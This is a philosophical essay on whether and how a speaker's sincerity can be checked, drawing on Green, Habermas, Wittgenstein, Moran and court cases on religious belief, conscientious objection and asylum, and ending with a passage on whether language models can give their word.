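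Mitchell Green, who criticised Kölbel, also tried to defend a limited version of Frege's sign against the objection that actors could use it. *On the autonomy of linguistic meaning* (1997) proposes that a sign should count as an indicator of force (whether someone is asserting, asking or ordering) if it indicates force in every speech act in which it occurs. An actor who recites a line is not performing a speech act of his own, so he is not a counterexample. The phrase "as I maintain" seems to meet this standard. Someone who says "If Ana has been paid, as I maintain, she can repay Ben" asserts that Ana has been paid, even though the sentence presents it as a condition. But a liar does perform a speech act, and she can say "as I maintain" about something she doesn't believe.

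### What someone risks by asserting something

Green also has a reply that gives Ben more evidence to consider. He distinguishes three commitments that a speaker makes when she asserts something. Liability means she is wrong if the assertion is false. Frankness requires her to believe it. Fidelity requires her to give strong reasons if challenged, and perhaps also to act as though the assertion is true. Weaker speech acts carry weaker commitments. A conjecture requires only some justification, and a sheer guess requires none, though it can still be wrong.

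Green suggests that, because of these commitments, an appropriately made assertion is compelling evidence that the speaker believes it. He compares it to what biologists call a handicap, a signal that is reliable because it puts the signaler at a disadvantage. According to Eriksson (2011), insincere speakers risk criticism, a loss of credibility and a damaged reputation.

Suppose Ana tells Ben, when asking him for a loan, that her salary arrives on Thursday. If it doesn't, he will find out and refuse to lend to her again. Ana will think this risk is small if she believes the salary is coming, but will expect to be caught if she has just lost her job. She is therefore more likely to make the claim if she believes it, so Ben can reasonably become somewhat more confident that she does.

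This evidence is only as good as the chance that a lie will have consequences for her. If she plans to leave town on Thursday, Ben's anger on Friday will not matter to her. Her apology is even less risky, because later events are unlikely to prove that she was not sorry. Liability also depends on whether a statement is true, so a sincere speaker can lose credibility for a mistake, while a liar whose statement happens to be true may lose none.

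The word "appropriately" also matters, because a lie violates frankness and so is not an appropriate assertion. Green acknowledges that hearers cannot always tell whether a speaker is expressing her own view or only appearing to. Ben would need to know that Ana was not lying before he could count her statement as compelling evidence of what she believes. Otherwise, he has only the weaker evidence that comes from what she stands to lose. This is compatible with Davidson's argument, since the words alone still do not certify her sincerity.

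### The scope of the argument

Even signs that are easy to fake can carry some information. In the example of the hundred debtors, the sign became useless only once every liar was using it. Some people who are willing to lie might not be willing to swear to the lie, and if they exist, Ben can learn something from a refusal to swear. But he doesn't know how many of them there are, and he worries most about liars who would swear to anything.

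Davidson's argument applies to signs that people can produce at will and with little to lose. It does not rule out a costly signal, such as leaving a valuable cello with Ben until the debt is paid, which Ana would be less willing to do if she planned to leave town. It also does not rule out a sign that she cannot control, such as a blush or a pattern of brain activity, if it occurs when she lies but not when she is sincere.

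## The view that sincerity is judged from conduct

Ben could watch what Ana does instead of looking for a sign in her email. He will be more inclined to think she meant what she wrote if she takes on extra shifts, and less inclined if he hears that she is selling her furniture and asking about trains. The German philosopher and social theorist Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) made this habit part of his theory of communication. He held that people can settle most disputes about what someone has said by arguing, but can check sincerity only by comparing what the speaker says with what she does.

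### Three claims in one sentence

Habermas uses the term "validity claim" for a speaker's claim that the hearer ought to accept the utterance in a certain respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* explains that in speech aimed at cooperation, a speaker makes three such claims at once, even if only one is in the foreground: that what she says is true, that it is right for her to say it in this situation, and that she is sincere.

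Ana assumes in her email that she will have the money by Friday, which is a matter of truth. In promising it to Ben, she claims to be entitled to make that promise, which is a matter of rightness. She also claims to have the regret and the intention that her words express. Ben can object to each of these separately, by saying that she doesn't get paid until Monday, that she owes the money to her landlord first, or that she doesn't mean it.

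If he makes either of the first two objections, Ana can answer with reasons. She might forward a letter from her employer giving the date of her next payday, or explain that her landlord has agreed to wait. Habermas calls this kind of exchange discourse. The participants stop taking the disputed claim for granted and test it by argument, and ideally only the better argument decides the outcome.

He does not think that discourse can settle the third objection. Claims about one's own feelings, desires and beliefs can be assessed rationally, but this is done by comparing them with behaviour. The encyclopedia gives the example of a son who claims to care deeply about his parents but never pays them any attention, which is a reason to doubt his sincerity. The translator's introduction to Habermas (2001), *On the Pragmatics of Social Interaction*, likewise says that a challenged speaker either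 justifies her claim by argument or "shows by her actions that she is sincere".

This asymmetry arises because Ben doesn't have to trust Ana to treat the employer's letter as evidence about payday. If she argues that she is sincere, though, she will probably tell him how badly she has been sleeping and how often she thinks about the debt, and he has to trust her about those things too. So in Habermas's view, a speaker who expresses an intention takes on a different kind of obligation, to prove trustworthy by acting on it afterwards.

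The asymmetry is less sharp than he makes it sound. Ben and his sister can argue about whether Ana is sincere much as they would argue about anything else, by offering evidence and criticising each other's inferences. Ana can join in by producing the receipt for a bicycle she sold to raise the money. The evidence that counts is different, though, because Ana's own word carries little weight when her word is what Ben doubts. The argument therefore has to be about her conduct.

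Critics have also doubted whether there are exactly three validity claims. The newer edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* reports Dorschel's objection that a hearer might reject an utterance because of its volume or style. It also reports Heath's argument that only the claim to truth helps determine what an utterance means. Both objections are serious for Habermas's theory of meaning, but Ben could accept them and still check Ana's sincerity against her behaviour.

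### From conduct to a state of mind

Behaviour rarely points to a single state of mind. *The Trouble with Being Earnest* (Markovits 2006) gives the example of an American who says that he fully supports the Libertarian Party but has consistently not voted for it. He may be insincere, or he may think that the party can't win and prefer to vote against the candidate he fears most. We can't infer his political loyalties from his votes without knowing what he believes about the election, and he could be lying about that too. Similarly, a son who stays away from his parents may do so because he cares about them and is convinced that they are ashamed of him.

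In a related complaint, Markovits argues that the ideal of sincerity in politics oversimplifies human psychology, because people often act from several intentions at once. Ana might intend to pay on Friday and also hope that Ben will forget. If she then does nothing until Friday afternoon, her conduct is what we would expect from this mixture of intentions, and calling her simply sincere or insincere would be misleading.

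People also check sincerity less often than Habermas's theory allows. Markovits points out that the sincerity norm includes not casting doubt on the sincerity of others, so a person who raises a doubt disrupts the conversation and may look uncooperative. Speakers who advertise their plain manner as free of rhetoric are better protected from such doubts, and Markovits worries about this manner, which she calls hyper-sincerity. In 2000 Senator John McCain campaigned for the presidency from a bus with "Straight Talk Express" painted on its side, and it is awkward to ask a candidate who presents himself this way whether he means what he says. Her argument concerns only politics, but Ben may hesitate to question Ana for similar reasons if she is a friend.

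Ben may learn a good deal about Monday from Ana's later conduct, but only after he has decided whether to wait for his money. To judge her apology, he might look at whether she becomes more careful about debts, which could take years.

### A deceiver who never slips

Kim Philby worked for British intelligence from 1940 and spied for the Soviet Union throughout. His colleagues saw far more of his conduct than Ben has seen of Ana's, and most of it was what they would expect from a loyal and gifted officer. He came under suspicion in 1951 and lost his post, but in 1955 the Foreign Secretary told Parliament there was no reason to conclude that he had betrayed his country. Philby then invited reporters to his mother's flat and denied everything, but he fled to Moscow in 1963.

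A defender of the conduct view can reply that Philby's conduct did show where his loyalties lay. Anyone who had watched him pass documents to Soviet officers would have known, but he controlled which part of his conduct other people saw. On this reply, sincerity still consists in conduct or leaves traces in it, and Philby's case shows only how much of that conduct a determined liar can hide from people who are looking for it.

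The reply doesn't work for every deceiver. Imagine a second son, who visits his parents each Sunday, does their shopping and sits with them in hospital, all because he wants to inherit the house. He dies in an accident before they do. Nothing he did conflicted with his professed love. One could say that he would have stopped visiting if his parents had changed their wills, and that this makes him insincere. But they never changed their wills, so nobody saw what he would have done, and his parents had the same evidence that a loving son would have given them.

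Habermas accounts for such people by distinguishing communicative action, in which people try to reach an understanding, from strategic action, in which they try to get what they want by influencing others. A liar acts strategically while letting the hearer believe that they are trying to reach an understanding. Habermas argues that this is parasitic on honest communication, because a lie works only if the hearer takes the words in the normal way. If Habermas is right, lying could not be the general rule. That is some comfort to Ben, but he cannot use the argument to tell when someone is lying.

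A further consolation with promises is that Ana could not keep imitating a debtor who intends to pay without eventually paying. Ben would get his money even if she were deceiving him perfectly. He would lack only the knowledge of what she had in mind, which matters a great deal to the parents in the example but perhaps very little to a creditor.

### People who deceive themselves

The son who neglects his parents may believe every word he says about caring for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that insincerity of this sort may involve self-deception rather than deliberate lying. His words and behaviour don't match in either case, so Ben's friends, or the son's parents, can't tell from the mismatch alone whether they are dealing with a liar.

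More evidence can help to tell the two apart. A liar has reason to behave differently when he thinks his parents won't find out, and he might complain to his friends about having to call home. A self-deceived son would tell his friends what he tells his parents, and might be hurt if they laughed. But his parents would mainly learn from this that he believes he cares. Whether that makes him sincere depends on what "sincere" means, which evidence alone can't settle.

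Habermas describes a marriage in which one spouse deceives herself about her feelings for the other. Normally, someone who doubts a claim can challenge it, and the speaker has to back it up. In this marriage neither partner challenges the other, because the answer could threaten one partner's understanding of who she is. They interrupt each other, break off, or restate a disagreement as an agreement, and so keep up the appearance of mutual understanding. The conduct view relies on someone being willing to compare a speaker's words with her conduct, and the people with the best opportunity to do this may have the most to lose.

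### Wittgenstein on imponderable evidence

Late in Part II of the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asks whether there is such a thing as expert judgment about whether an expression of feeling is genuine. He answers that some people judge better than others, and that those who know human nature better will generally make more accurate predictions. He says that some people, though not everyone, can learn this through experience rather than by taking a course, and that a teacher can help only by giving the right tip at the right moment. There are rules, but they do not form a system, and only an experienced person can apply them.

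Such a judge relies partly on what Wittgenstein calls "imponderable" evidence, which nobody can weigh or measure. His examples are subtleties of glance, gesture and tone. Someone may be able to tell a genuinely loving look from a pretended one but be unable to describe the difference. Ben's grandmother, for example, may see from Ana's face that Ana is sorry, yet be unable to tell Ben how she knows.

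Wittgenstein thought she could still be corrected. He allows that a judgment about a look can have ponderable confirmation. He also imagines imponderable evidence for the chemical structure of a substance, and remarks that it would have to be borne out by consequences that can be weighed. An old goldsmith might claim to know gold from its feel in the hand. A laboratory could test him with fifty bars, some of them gold-plated tungsten, and count his mistakes. If he made none, it wouldn't matter that he couldn't explain how he knew.

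Ben could count his grandmother's mistakes too, but only in predicting what people do. He could have her meet fifty debtors and predict which of them will pay, then record who does. But payment is a poor measure of sincerity, as Ana's frozen bank account and her brother show, so a perfect score would show only that his grandmother is an excellent judge of who pays. In experiments, people who judge whether strangers are lying do only slightly better than chance, so Ben should be cautious about trusting relatives who are confident in their judgment. Those experiments mostly use brief encounters, though, and Wittgenstein was writing about long experience of people, often of the particular person being judged.

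Imponderable evidence does badly on the four marks almost by definition. Another examiner can't repeat the grandmother's check because she can't give instructions for it. Such evidence may be harder to fake than evidence judged by a rule, since a liar can learn a rule and act accordingly but can't study a cue that nobody can name. He can still practise in front of people until they believe him, as actors do.

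### Uncertainty in the rules of evidence

Suppose Ben's grandmother and sister have both known Ana since she was a child. They have seen and remember the same things, and they agree about all of them, but one says that Ana is sorry and the other says that she isn't. A natural explanation is that each is guessing at something hidden inside Ana, and that they would agree if they could see it.

In late notes, published posthumously as *Remarks on the Philosophy of Psychology* and *Last Writings on the Philosophy of Psychology*, Wittgenstein suggests instead that the uncertainty lies in the rules of evidence themselves. For gold, the rules determine what follows from a given density and speed of sound, so if two assayers disagree, either their measurements differ or one of them has made a mistake. For regret, nothing determines exactly how much a flat tone of voice counts against an offer to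 pay interest, so two competent judges can weigh these differently without breaking a rule. Wittgenstein treats this looseness as part of the concept of such feelings, not as a defect in it. On his account, the picture of a hidden interior depicts the uncertainty people already have about each other but does not explain it.

He did not mean that everything about other minds is doubtful. He says that when someone is writhing in pain with an evident cause, he doesn't think the person's feelings are still hidden from him. The looseness matters in subtle cases, which are common when judging sincerity.

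On one reading of these notes, the indeterminacy extends to mental states. If no possible evidence could settle whether Ana is sorry, there may be no fact about whether she is, just as there may be no fact about exactly when a hill becomes a mountain. A lack of agreed rules is not enough to support this reading, because people have often lacked rules for detecting things that existed all along. The reading also requires the premise that only the rules for applying a word like "sorry" could settle whether it applies. Someone who thinks regret is a state of Ana's brain will reject that premise and expect neuroscience to show that the grandmother or the sister was wrong.

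### Judges who have to decide

Courts often have to decide, by a deadline, whether someone honestly believes something, and they rely on witnesses and documents to do it. American courts have done this most often in cases about religion, where the Constitution limits what they may ask.

*United States v. Ballard* (1944) concerned a family that led a religious movement called "I Am". Guy Ballard, who had died before the trial, had claimed to be a divine messenger, and the family claimed they could heal the sick. Prosecutors charged his widow Edna and his son Donald with using the mail to defraud people. The trial judge told the jury to ignore whether the claims were true and to decide whether the defendants honestly believed them. The jury convicted. An appeals court ordered a new trial because it thought the jury should have considered truth as well, and the Supreme Court reversed that decision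 five to four. Justice Douglas wrote that "men may believe what they cannot prove" and that no jury may decide whether a religious doctrine is true.

So the majority separated truth from sincerity, much as Habermas later did, and allowed a jury to examine only sincerity. Justice Jackson objected that sincerity can't be examined on its own, because he could not see how the government could prove that the Ballards knew something was false without being allowed to prove that it was false. In ordinary life, whether a claim is believable is the best evidence of whether the person making it believes it. If a dealer sells a car with "new brakes" and the car has no brakes, a jury can conclude that he lied even if he never admits it. A juror who finds a religion absurd will reason in the same way, whatever the judge tells her. Jackson also pointed out that religious teachers take their doctrines literally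 to different degrees, and asked how much disbelief amounts to fraud. Although he thought the Ballards' teachings were humbug, he would have dismissed the charges and ended "this business of judicially examining other people's faiths".

Jackson is right that the majority removed the most useful evidence, but he overstates how little remains. Chief Justice Stone, also dissenting, pointed out that if a defendant said he had shaken hands with a saint in San Francisco on a certain day, the prosecution could show that he had never been there. Private letters, account books and remarks to colleagues can also reveal disbelief without anyone ruling on theology. Such evidence works best against careless frauds. The courts never reached a final verdict on the Ballards' sincerity, because the Supreme Court threw out the case in 1946 over the exclusion of women from the juries.

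### Conscientious objectors

American draft law exempted men whose religious training and belief led them to oppose all war. In *Witmer v. United States* (1955), a Jehovah's Witness had been convicted of refusing to join the army after his draft board rejected his claim to this exemption. His conviction depended on whether the board had been entitled to reject the claim. The Supreme Court called his sincerity "purely a subjective question". It said that objective facts mattered only if they helped to answer that question, but that any fact that cast doubt on his truthfulness was relevant.

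The evidence against Witmer was mostly his own words. When he asked for a deferment as a farm worker, he promised to contribute to the war effort by producing more. Later he said he could not help the war even indirectly, because the boy who makes the snowballs is as responsible as the boy who throws them. The Court thought this inconsistency gave the board enough reason to doubt him, and upheld the conviction. It did not decide for itself that he was insincere. Courts at the time overturned a board's classification only if it had no basis in fact, so a classification could stand even if the board had misjudged the man.

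The inconsistency is also weaker evidence than the Court suggests. A frightened young man may promise whatever he thinks the form requires and only work out his principles when questioned. If so, he went to prison because of his first statement, although his second was the sincere one.

In *United States v. Seeger* (1965), by contrast, Daniel Seeger's sincerity was never in dispute. The law required belief in relation to a Supreme Being, and he preferred not to answer yes or no when the form asked whether he believed in one. He cited Plato, Aristotle and Spinoza, and described a devotion to goodness for its own sake. The Court unanimously found in his favour, holding that a belief qualifies if it is sincere and occupies a place in the person's life parallel to that of belief in God for an orthodox believer. Draft boards could not reject a belief because they found it incomprehensible, but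 they still had to decide whether the man truly held it. The Court called this a question of fact and the threshold question in every case.

Seeger's test makes more of a man's conduct relevant, since how he lives shows the place a belief has in his life. It also removes a convenient check when a man's creed is private, because he has no congregation that the draft board can ask about his attendance, as it could with a Quaker.

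### Asylum seekers

In Europe, some of the hardest findings of this kind concern people who seek asylum because they face persecution as homosexuals. An applicant normally knows his own orientation, so if his claim about it is false, he is almost certainly lying.

The EU Court of Justice considered three such men, known as A, B and C, in 2014. The Dutch authorities had disbelieved them, and their protection against being sent home was at stake. One of them had offered to take a test or to perform a homosexual act, and another had submitted a film of himself with a man. The Court held that officials need not accept an applicant's word as proof, and may examine whether his account is coherent and plausible. It then ruled out a good deal of what officials had been using or might have been offered:

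- detailed questions about sexual practices
- sexual acts, "tests" or films of intimate acts, even if the applicant volunteers them
- conclusions based only on stereotypes, such as his knowledge of gay organisations
- a finding that he is lying merely because he did not mention his orientation at the first opportunity

The Court excluded the films mainly to protect human dignity, and it feared that accepting one would in effect oblige other applicants to produce them. It added that such evidence does not necessarily prove anything, which is plainly correct, since people can act in a film. The last item, the applicant's silence, may suggest that he hadn't yet invented his story, but he may also have stayed silent because he has spent his life hiding the fact from officials.

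In *F* (2018), a Nigerian man applied for asylum in Hungary. The authorities found no fundamental contradictions in his statements, but rejected his claim because a psychologist's report did not confirm that he was gay. The psychologist had asked him to draw a person in the rain and had used the Rorschach inkblots and the Szondi test, in which the subject picks the most and least appealing faces from a set of photographs. The Court ruled that authorities may not use such tests to determine sexual orientation. It accepted that expert reports can sometimes help assess an asylum claim, but the expert's methods must be sufficiently reliable by international scientific standards, and authorities may not base a decision on the report alone.

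That requirement applies to psychologists. The Court also said that properly trained officials can judge whether an applicant's statements are consistent and plausible, but it did not ask for evidence that they do so reliably.

### A refusal to take a test

Recent American disputes often concern vaccination and testing at work, where employers must accommodate sincere religious beliefs unless this would cause undue hardship. In *Detwiler v. Mid-Columbia Medical Center* (2025), an employee of an Oregon medical centre refused regular COVID-19 tests with a nasal swab. She believed a chemical on the swabs causes cancer and that her faith obliged her to protect her body from harm. The centre dismissed her, and she sued.

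The federal appeals court for the western states ruled against her without finding that she was insincere. The court had not yet heard evidence in her case, so the judges assumed her account of her beliefs was true. They decided that her objection to the swab was a medical opinion, and that a general religious duty to look after one's body did not make it a religious belief. One judge dissented.

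The ruling shows how courts can avoid judging an employee's sincerity by deciding that her belief is of the wrong kind, however honestly she holds it. The outcome then depends on how she describes the connection between her faith and the swab, and an insincere employee with good advice could describe it better than a sincere employee without it.

### The courts and the four marks

Unlike a judgment by Ben's grandmother, a court's finding is public, reasoned and usually open to appeal. But appeal judges normally defer to the person who saw the witness, so an appeal is seldom a second, independent check on sincerity. The best evidence about whether different people would reach the same finding comes from comparing their decisions in similar cases. Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag did this for American asylum claims in *Refugee Roulette* (2007). In the Miami immigration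 court, a Colombian applicant had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building.

If the two judges received similar mixtures of cases, these figures imply a minimum rate of error. Suppose that half of the applicants deserved asylum. The first judge then wrongly refused at least 45 in every 100 applicants, and the second wrongly accepted at least 38. If the share of deserving applicants were different, the errors would be divided differently between the judges, but their two error rates would still add up to at least 83%. These judges are an extreme pair, and asylum judges also disagree about the law and about conditions in Colombia, so not all of these errors would be about honesty.

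Courts use standards of proof instead of the error rates a laboratory would use. A criminal jury must be sure beyond reasonable doubt, and a civil court usually decides what is more likely than not. These standards set how confident people must be before they decide, and who bears the risk if the evidence is poor, but they don't measure how often confident people are right. A jury could be sure of its verdict in each of a hundred fraud trials and be wrong in thirty of them.

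Researchers can estimate how often some kinds of verdict are wrong. Samuel Gross and colleagues (2014) used exonerations to estimate that at least 4% of people sentenced to death in the United States are innocent. This was possible because DNA or a new witness sometimes establishes, years later, who committed the crime. No comparable study of findings of sincerity seems to exist, and it is hard to see where researchers would get cases in which the truth is known. No laboratory test can show what a conscientious objector believed in 1955. Occasionally a claimant confesses to having lied, or investigators find letters in which he boasts of it, but a study would most need to count the successful liars who leave no such evidence.

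Legal practice is most vulnerable on the fourth mark, because fairness requires courts to publish their tests. During the Vietnam War, a pacifist organisation sold a *Handbook for Conscientious Objectors* that explained what draft boards asked and how they judged the answers. Sincere men needed it, since many were nineteen and had never had to put their convictions into words. But an insincere man could also buy a copy and use it to prepare a consistent story.

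## The view that a speaker's word is an assurance, not evidence

In *Problems of Sincerity*, the philosopher Richard Moran (2005) thinks that when one person tells another something, she gives her word, which is different from giving evidence about herself. In his view, this is what Ana does in her email to Ben. Draft boards, judges and Ben's grandmother all treat what a person says as one more clue to what is in her mind, and Moran thinks this misdescribes telling.

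### If minds were open to view

Moran begins with a passage in which the third-century philosopher Plotinus imagines souls that have left their bodies and don't need to speak, because each knows at once what is in the others. The passage suggests a familiar account of why sincerity matters. We want to know what other people believe and feel, their words are usually our best access to it, and we can rely on those words only if they are sincere. On this account, speech is a poor substitute for mind-reading, and anyone who could read minds should be glad to give up speech.

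Suppose Ben could perceive, with no chance of error, that Ana is sorry and intends to pay by Friday. She says nothing, but he now knows everything that a sincere email would have told him, and knows it more securely. Moran claims that Ben still lacks something, and he argues for this from apologies and thanks. Sometimes a woman's face shows more plainly than any words could that she is sorry, yet the person she has wronged still wants her to say so. When she does, she acknowledges the regret as hers, addresses it to him, and accepts responsibility for his knowing about it, none of which she does if he merely notices her regret.

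The difference is greater with a promise. If Ben only perceives that Ana intends to pay, she can change her mind on Wednesday without breaking her word, because she hasn't given it. If she changes her mind after promising in the email, he has a right to complain.

Moran describes the difference as a difference between two senses of "express". Fear can express itself in a man's trembling hand, and if he turns out to have been only cold, we no longer say the trembling expressed fear. But a person can express a belief she doesn't have, as liars do. A liar may also reveal contempt for his hearer by the way he lies. The hearer has to work out what to make of the contempt himself, since the liar never offered it to him. But he can ask the liar to explain and justify the lie itself, because the liar presented it as something to believe.

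The claim covers only cases where one person tells another something and wants to be believed. It does not cover a student in a history exam who gives the causes of the American Civil War as her lecturer taught them, while privately disagreeing. She makes assertions, but the examiner wants to know whether she understood the lectures and need not care what she thinks.

In the essay *Getting Told and Being Believed*, Moran holds that a speaker turns her utterance into a reason for belief by explicitly assuming responsibility for its truth. Boyer (2019), in *La parole donnée*, a review of Moran's later book *The Exchange of Words* (2018), illustrates ordinary evidence with the film *Blow-Up*, in which a photographer enlarges one of his pictures and discovers that he has photographed a murder. A court could use the picture as evidence even though he had no idea what he was recording. A speaker,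 however, can't give an assurance unknowingly. If she says "I will repay you by Friday" in her sleep, she hasn't promised anything.

The speaker must also give her assurance freely. Lawlor (2019), in *Telling as Joint Action*, quotes Moran as saying that a statement has this special value for the hearer "only as a free declaration". Moran's standard for freedom is low. He counts things that people blurt out or say under duress, but not words produced by stimulating the speaker's brain with an electrode. Lawlor doubts that even this low standard is consistent with the rest of his view. In her example, a woman playing tennis blurts out to her friend that he is terribly competitive, and realises what she has said only when she hears it. Moran holds that speakers know what they are doing without having to observe themselves, but this woman apparently had to hear herself first.

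Mind-reading would also show Ben what Ana actually feels, which sincere speech may not. Moran calls a speaker sincere if she says what she takes herself to believe, and she may be wrong about that. A man who has repressed the belief that he is a coward might call himself one to get sympathy. He would be saying what he actually believes, but insincerely, because he doesn't think he believes it. So Ben can learn from Ana's apology only how she understands her own feelings. But he can assume that she has considered the matter and is ready to answer for what she says, which he couldn't assume about a feeling he had detected by telepathy.

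### An invitation to trust

Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, reaches a similar view by asking what goes wrong when a hearer refuses to take someone's word. If a woman tells a man that it is noon and he doesn't treat this as any reason to believe it, he slights her. If he had only overheard her telling someone else, he could have ignored the remark without slighting anyone. Hinchman's explanation is that, in the first case, she invited him to trust her and he declined. He wouldn't be slighting her if he had seen her bang her watch against a lamp-post a minute earlier, because he would then mistrust the watch, not her.

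His definition makes the hearer's understanding part of telling. A speaker tells a hearer something if she asserts it intending him to gain access to an entitlement to believe it by recognising this intention, and he does recognise it. The entitlement is prima facie, meaning that other information can defeat it. Understanding her makes the entitlement available to him, and he acquires it by trusting her. He may still not believe what she says if, for example, he trusts her to report the weather accurately but knows that the window she is looking at is really a painting.

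People sometimes go out of their way not to tell each other things, and Hinchman uses this to show that telling carries an extra burden. In one example, Stephen wants his partner to see that she was cruel to her mother, but he knows that saying so will start a row. He muses, as if to himself, that some of her remarks did seem a bit cruel. She can take this as evidence of what he thinks, but she can't demand that he justify it to her, because he has been careful not to say it to her. A speaker can also openly withdraw the invitation to trust them, by adding "don't take my word for it" and naming a book where the hearer can check.

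### Asking Ana for proof

On this view, if Ben answers Ana's email by asking her to prove that she means it, he is declining her invitation to trust her. He is treating the email as he would treat one she had sent to somebody else. If a test then convinced him, he would believe that she meant it because of the test, not because he trusted her. Similarly, a husband who has his wife followed for a month and learns that she is faithful has still not come to trust her.

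Hinchman's example of the watch shows that Ben can ask Ana some questions without giving offence. He can ask when her employer pays her, or whether her bank has sorted out its problems, because he is doubting somebody else. If he asked her to take a lie detector test, he would offend her, because he would be doubting Ana herself.

The argument shows that verification and trust are different ways of relying on a person, but not that Ben has to choose between verifying Ana's intention and accepting her promise. Banks investigate their borrowers thoroughly and still require a signature, because the signature creates an obligation that information alone can't. If Ben had proof of Ana's intention, he wouldn't need to trust her on that point, but he would still have a use for her promise. A doubt can also be hurtful without being mistaken, and swindlers depend on their victims' reluctance to offend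 them.

### An assurance from a liar

Suppose two debtors send Ben the same sentence, and one of them has already bought a train ticket out of town. Both have given him their word and invited his trust. If the assurance alone is his reason to believe them, he has as much reason to believe the one with the ticket as the other. Nickel says in *Assurance views of testimony* that a verbal guarantee doesn't by itself put a hearer in a better position, since the speaker could be lying, careless or incompetent.

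Elizabeth Fricker argued in *Against Gullibility* (1994) that a hearer should always monitor a speaker for signs that she is untrustworthy, and that anyone who believes what he hears without doing so is gullible. Jennifer Lackey turned the point into a dilemma for the assurance view in *Learning from Words* (2008). If giving one's word is enough to create a reason for belief, then thoroughly unreliable people can create such reasons at will. If it creates one only when the speaker is reliable, then the reason seems to come entirely from her reliability. *The Epistemology of Testimonial Trust* argues that neither half of the dilemma is convincing once we distinguish the kind of reason that guides a person to a reasonable belief from other kinds. The distinction helps explain why the victim of a good liar need not have been foolish, but it doesn't help Ben tell the two debtors apart.

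Lackey also raised the case of people who overhear. If Ben's sister reads the email over his shoulder, she seems to have as much reason as he has to expect the money, although Ana offered her nothing. Peter Graham, reviewing Moran's *The Exchange of Words* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that Moran, unlike Hinchman, can accept this. Only Ben has the right to complain if Ana lets him down, but anyone who knows he has that right can infer that she would not have risked his complaint without good grounds. Graham compares this to speed limits, which only the police may enforce but which give every driver a reason to expect others to keep to them.

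This is a sensible account of why people rely on each other's word, but it still depends on evidence. Ben's sister reasons from what Ana stands to lose, as Green does, and her inference fails in the same way if Ana is about to leave town.

Moran answered the objection before most of his critics made it. As Schmitt interprets him in *The Assurance View of Testimony*, Moran describes two stages. First, Ana gives Ben some reason to believe her by giving her word. Whether it is a good reason then depends on background conditions, including her sincerity and the care she has taken, and Moran allows that Ben may treat these as matters of evidence. But he insists that this evidence is relevant only once Ana has asserted something, because asserting is what gets her words "into the realm of epistemic assessment in the first place".

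He is right about the order of events, but his answer concedes most of what Fricker and Lackey wanted, because it makes the value of Ana's word depend on her sincerity, which her word can't establish. Putriningrum adds in *The Importance of Sincerity* that even sincere speakers often talk without considering what they are committing themselves to. Someone who says "we must have dinner soon" at the end of a party may believe it as she says it without taking on any responsibility for arranging a dinner.

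Schmitt also points out that carelessness undermines an assurance of fact but not a promise. If Ana carelessly assures Ben that it rained in Portland, he has no good reason to believe it. If she carelessly promises to pay him, she is still bound and he can hold her to it, although his right to the money is not evidence that he will get it.

The assurance view does better against the idea that a speaker's belief is all that a hearer could want. In an example that Nickel develops from Lawlor's work, Henrik wonders whether some leftovers in the refrigerator are still edible. A brain-wave detector accurately shows him that Serena believes they are. But Henrik has just had food poisoning and wants to be more careful than she normally is, so her belief may not settle the question for him. If she knows this and tells him that the food is fine, she is answering by his standards. Her word is then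 worth more to him than her belief, provided that he can trust her to have considered his need for caution. He can also refer anyone who challenges him to Serena, which philosophers call passing the buck.

### How hearers watch speakers

Psychologists have found that people neither simply trust what they are told nor demand proof of it. In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and six colleagues proposed that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. Sperber and colleagues compare these mechanisms, which mostly run in the background, to the way people on a busy street trust others not to bump into them while keeping half an eye on anyone who looks distracted. On their account, vigilance is the opposite of blind trust and makes ordinary trust possible.

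They distinguish vigilance towards the source of a message from vigilance towards its content. A hearer assesses whether the speaker is competent and well disposed, and also whether what she says fits with what he already knows. Children develop these abilities one at a time. In experiments that Olivier Mascaro and Sperber published in 2009, three-year-olds preferred to believe a kind informant over a nasty one. Children did not understand that what a liar tells them is false until they were four. They also began to recognise a lie at about four when they knew that someone wanted to deceive them, and they kept getting better at this over the next two years.

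Lawlor notes that a hearer can weigh a speaker's credibility before agreeing to listen or after understanding what the speaker wants him to believe. A passer-by who looks down and walks on when a street preacher tells him he is saved has weighed it before agreeing to listen. By contrast, *Take my word for it*, a Rhodes University thesis, argues that communication is impossible unless hearers recognise an obligation to take what they hear as sincere. That may be right as a default, but Ben can fully understand Ana's email while suspecting every word.

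Vigilance is not verification, and neither was the judgment of Ben's grandmother. But if Sperber and colleagues are right, Ben could not have taken Ana's word without any evidence, because he was assessing her before he had finished reading. The assurance view survives only as an explanation of what a successful test would leave out, which is the apology Ben would want from Ana even if he could measure her regret.

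### Whether a language model can give its word

A language model can write "I promise" or "you can rely on this" as fluently as Ana can. If a person's word is valuable because somebody answers for it, then what matters about such a sentence is whether the model can answer for anything, and who does if it can't. (Whether models have beliefs to be sincere about is a separate question.)

Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn say in *AI Assertion* that a system can assert things only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and the people it deals with can sanction it. A model trained only to continue text fails the first requirement. A model trained further to give correct answers may meet it, but Butlin and Viebahn argue that it still can't be sanctioned.

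Models do some of what Moran expects of a speaker. If a user challenges an answer, a chatbot will usually explain it, give reasons, or withdraw it and apologise. But it loses nothing by apologising, and it may well give the next user the same wrong answer. When developers retrain a model that makes mistakes, this looks more like recalibrating a scale than holding someone to account. One could still call it a kind of sanction, and the contrast is not perfectly sharp, since people also punish each other partly to change how they behave.

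A person or a company could take responsibility for what the machine says instead. In *What Might Machines Mean?* (2022), Mitchell Green and Jan Michel suggest that artificial speakers typically perform speech acts as proxies for the people who created them. Philip Nickel proposed in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (2013) that law or convention could assign responsibility for a machine's statements to somebody else.

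In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel, and it refused to pay. Air Canada suggested to the tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", found the airline responsible for everything on its website, and ordered it to pay Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

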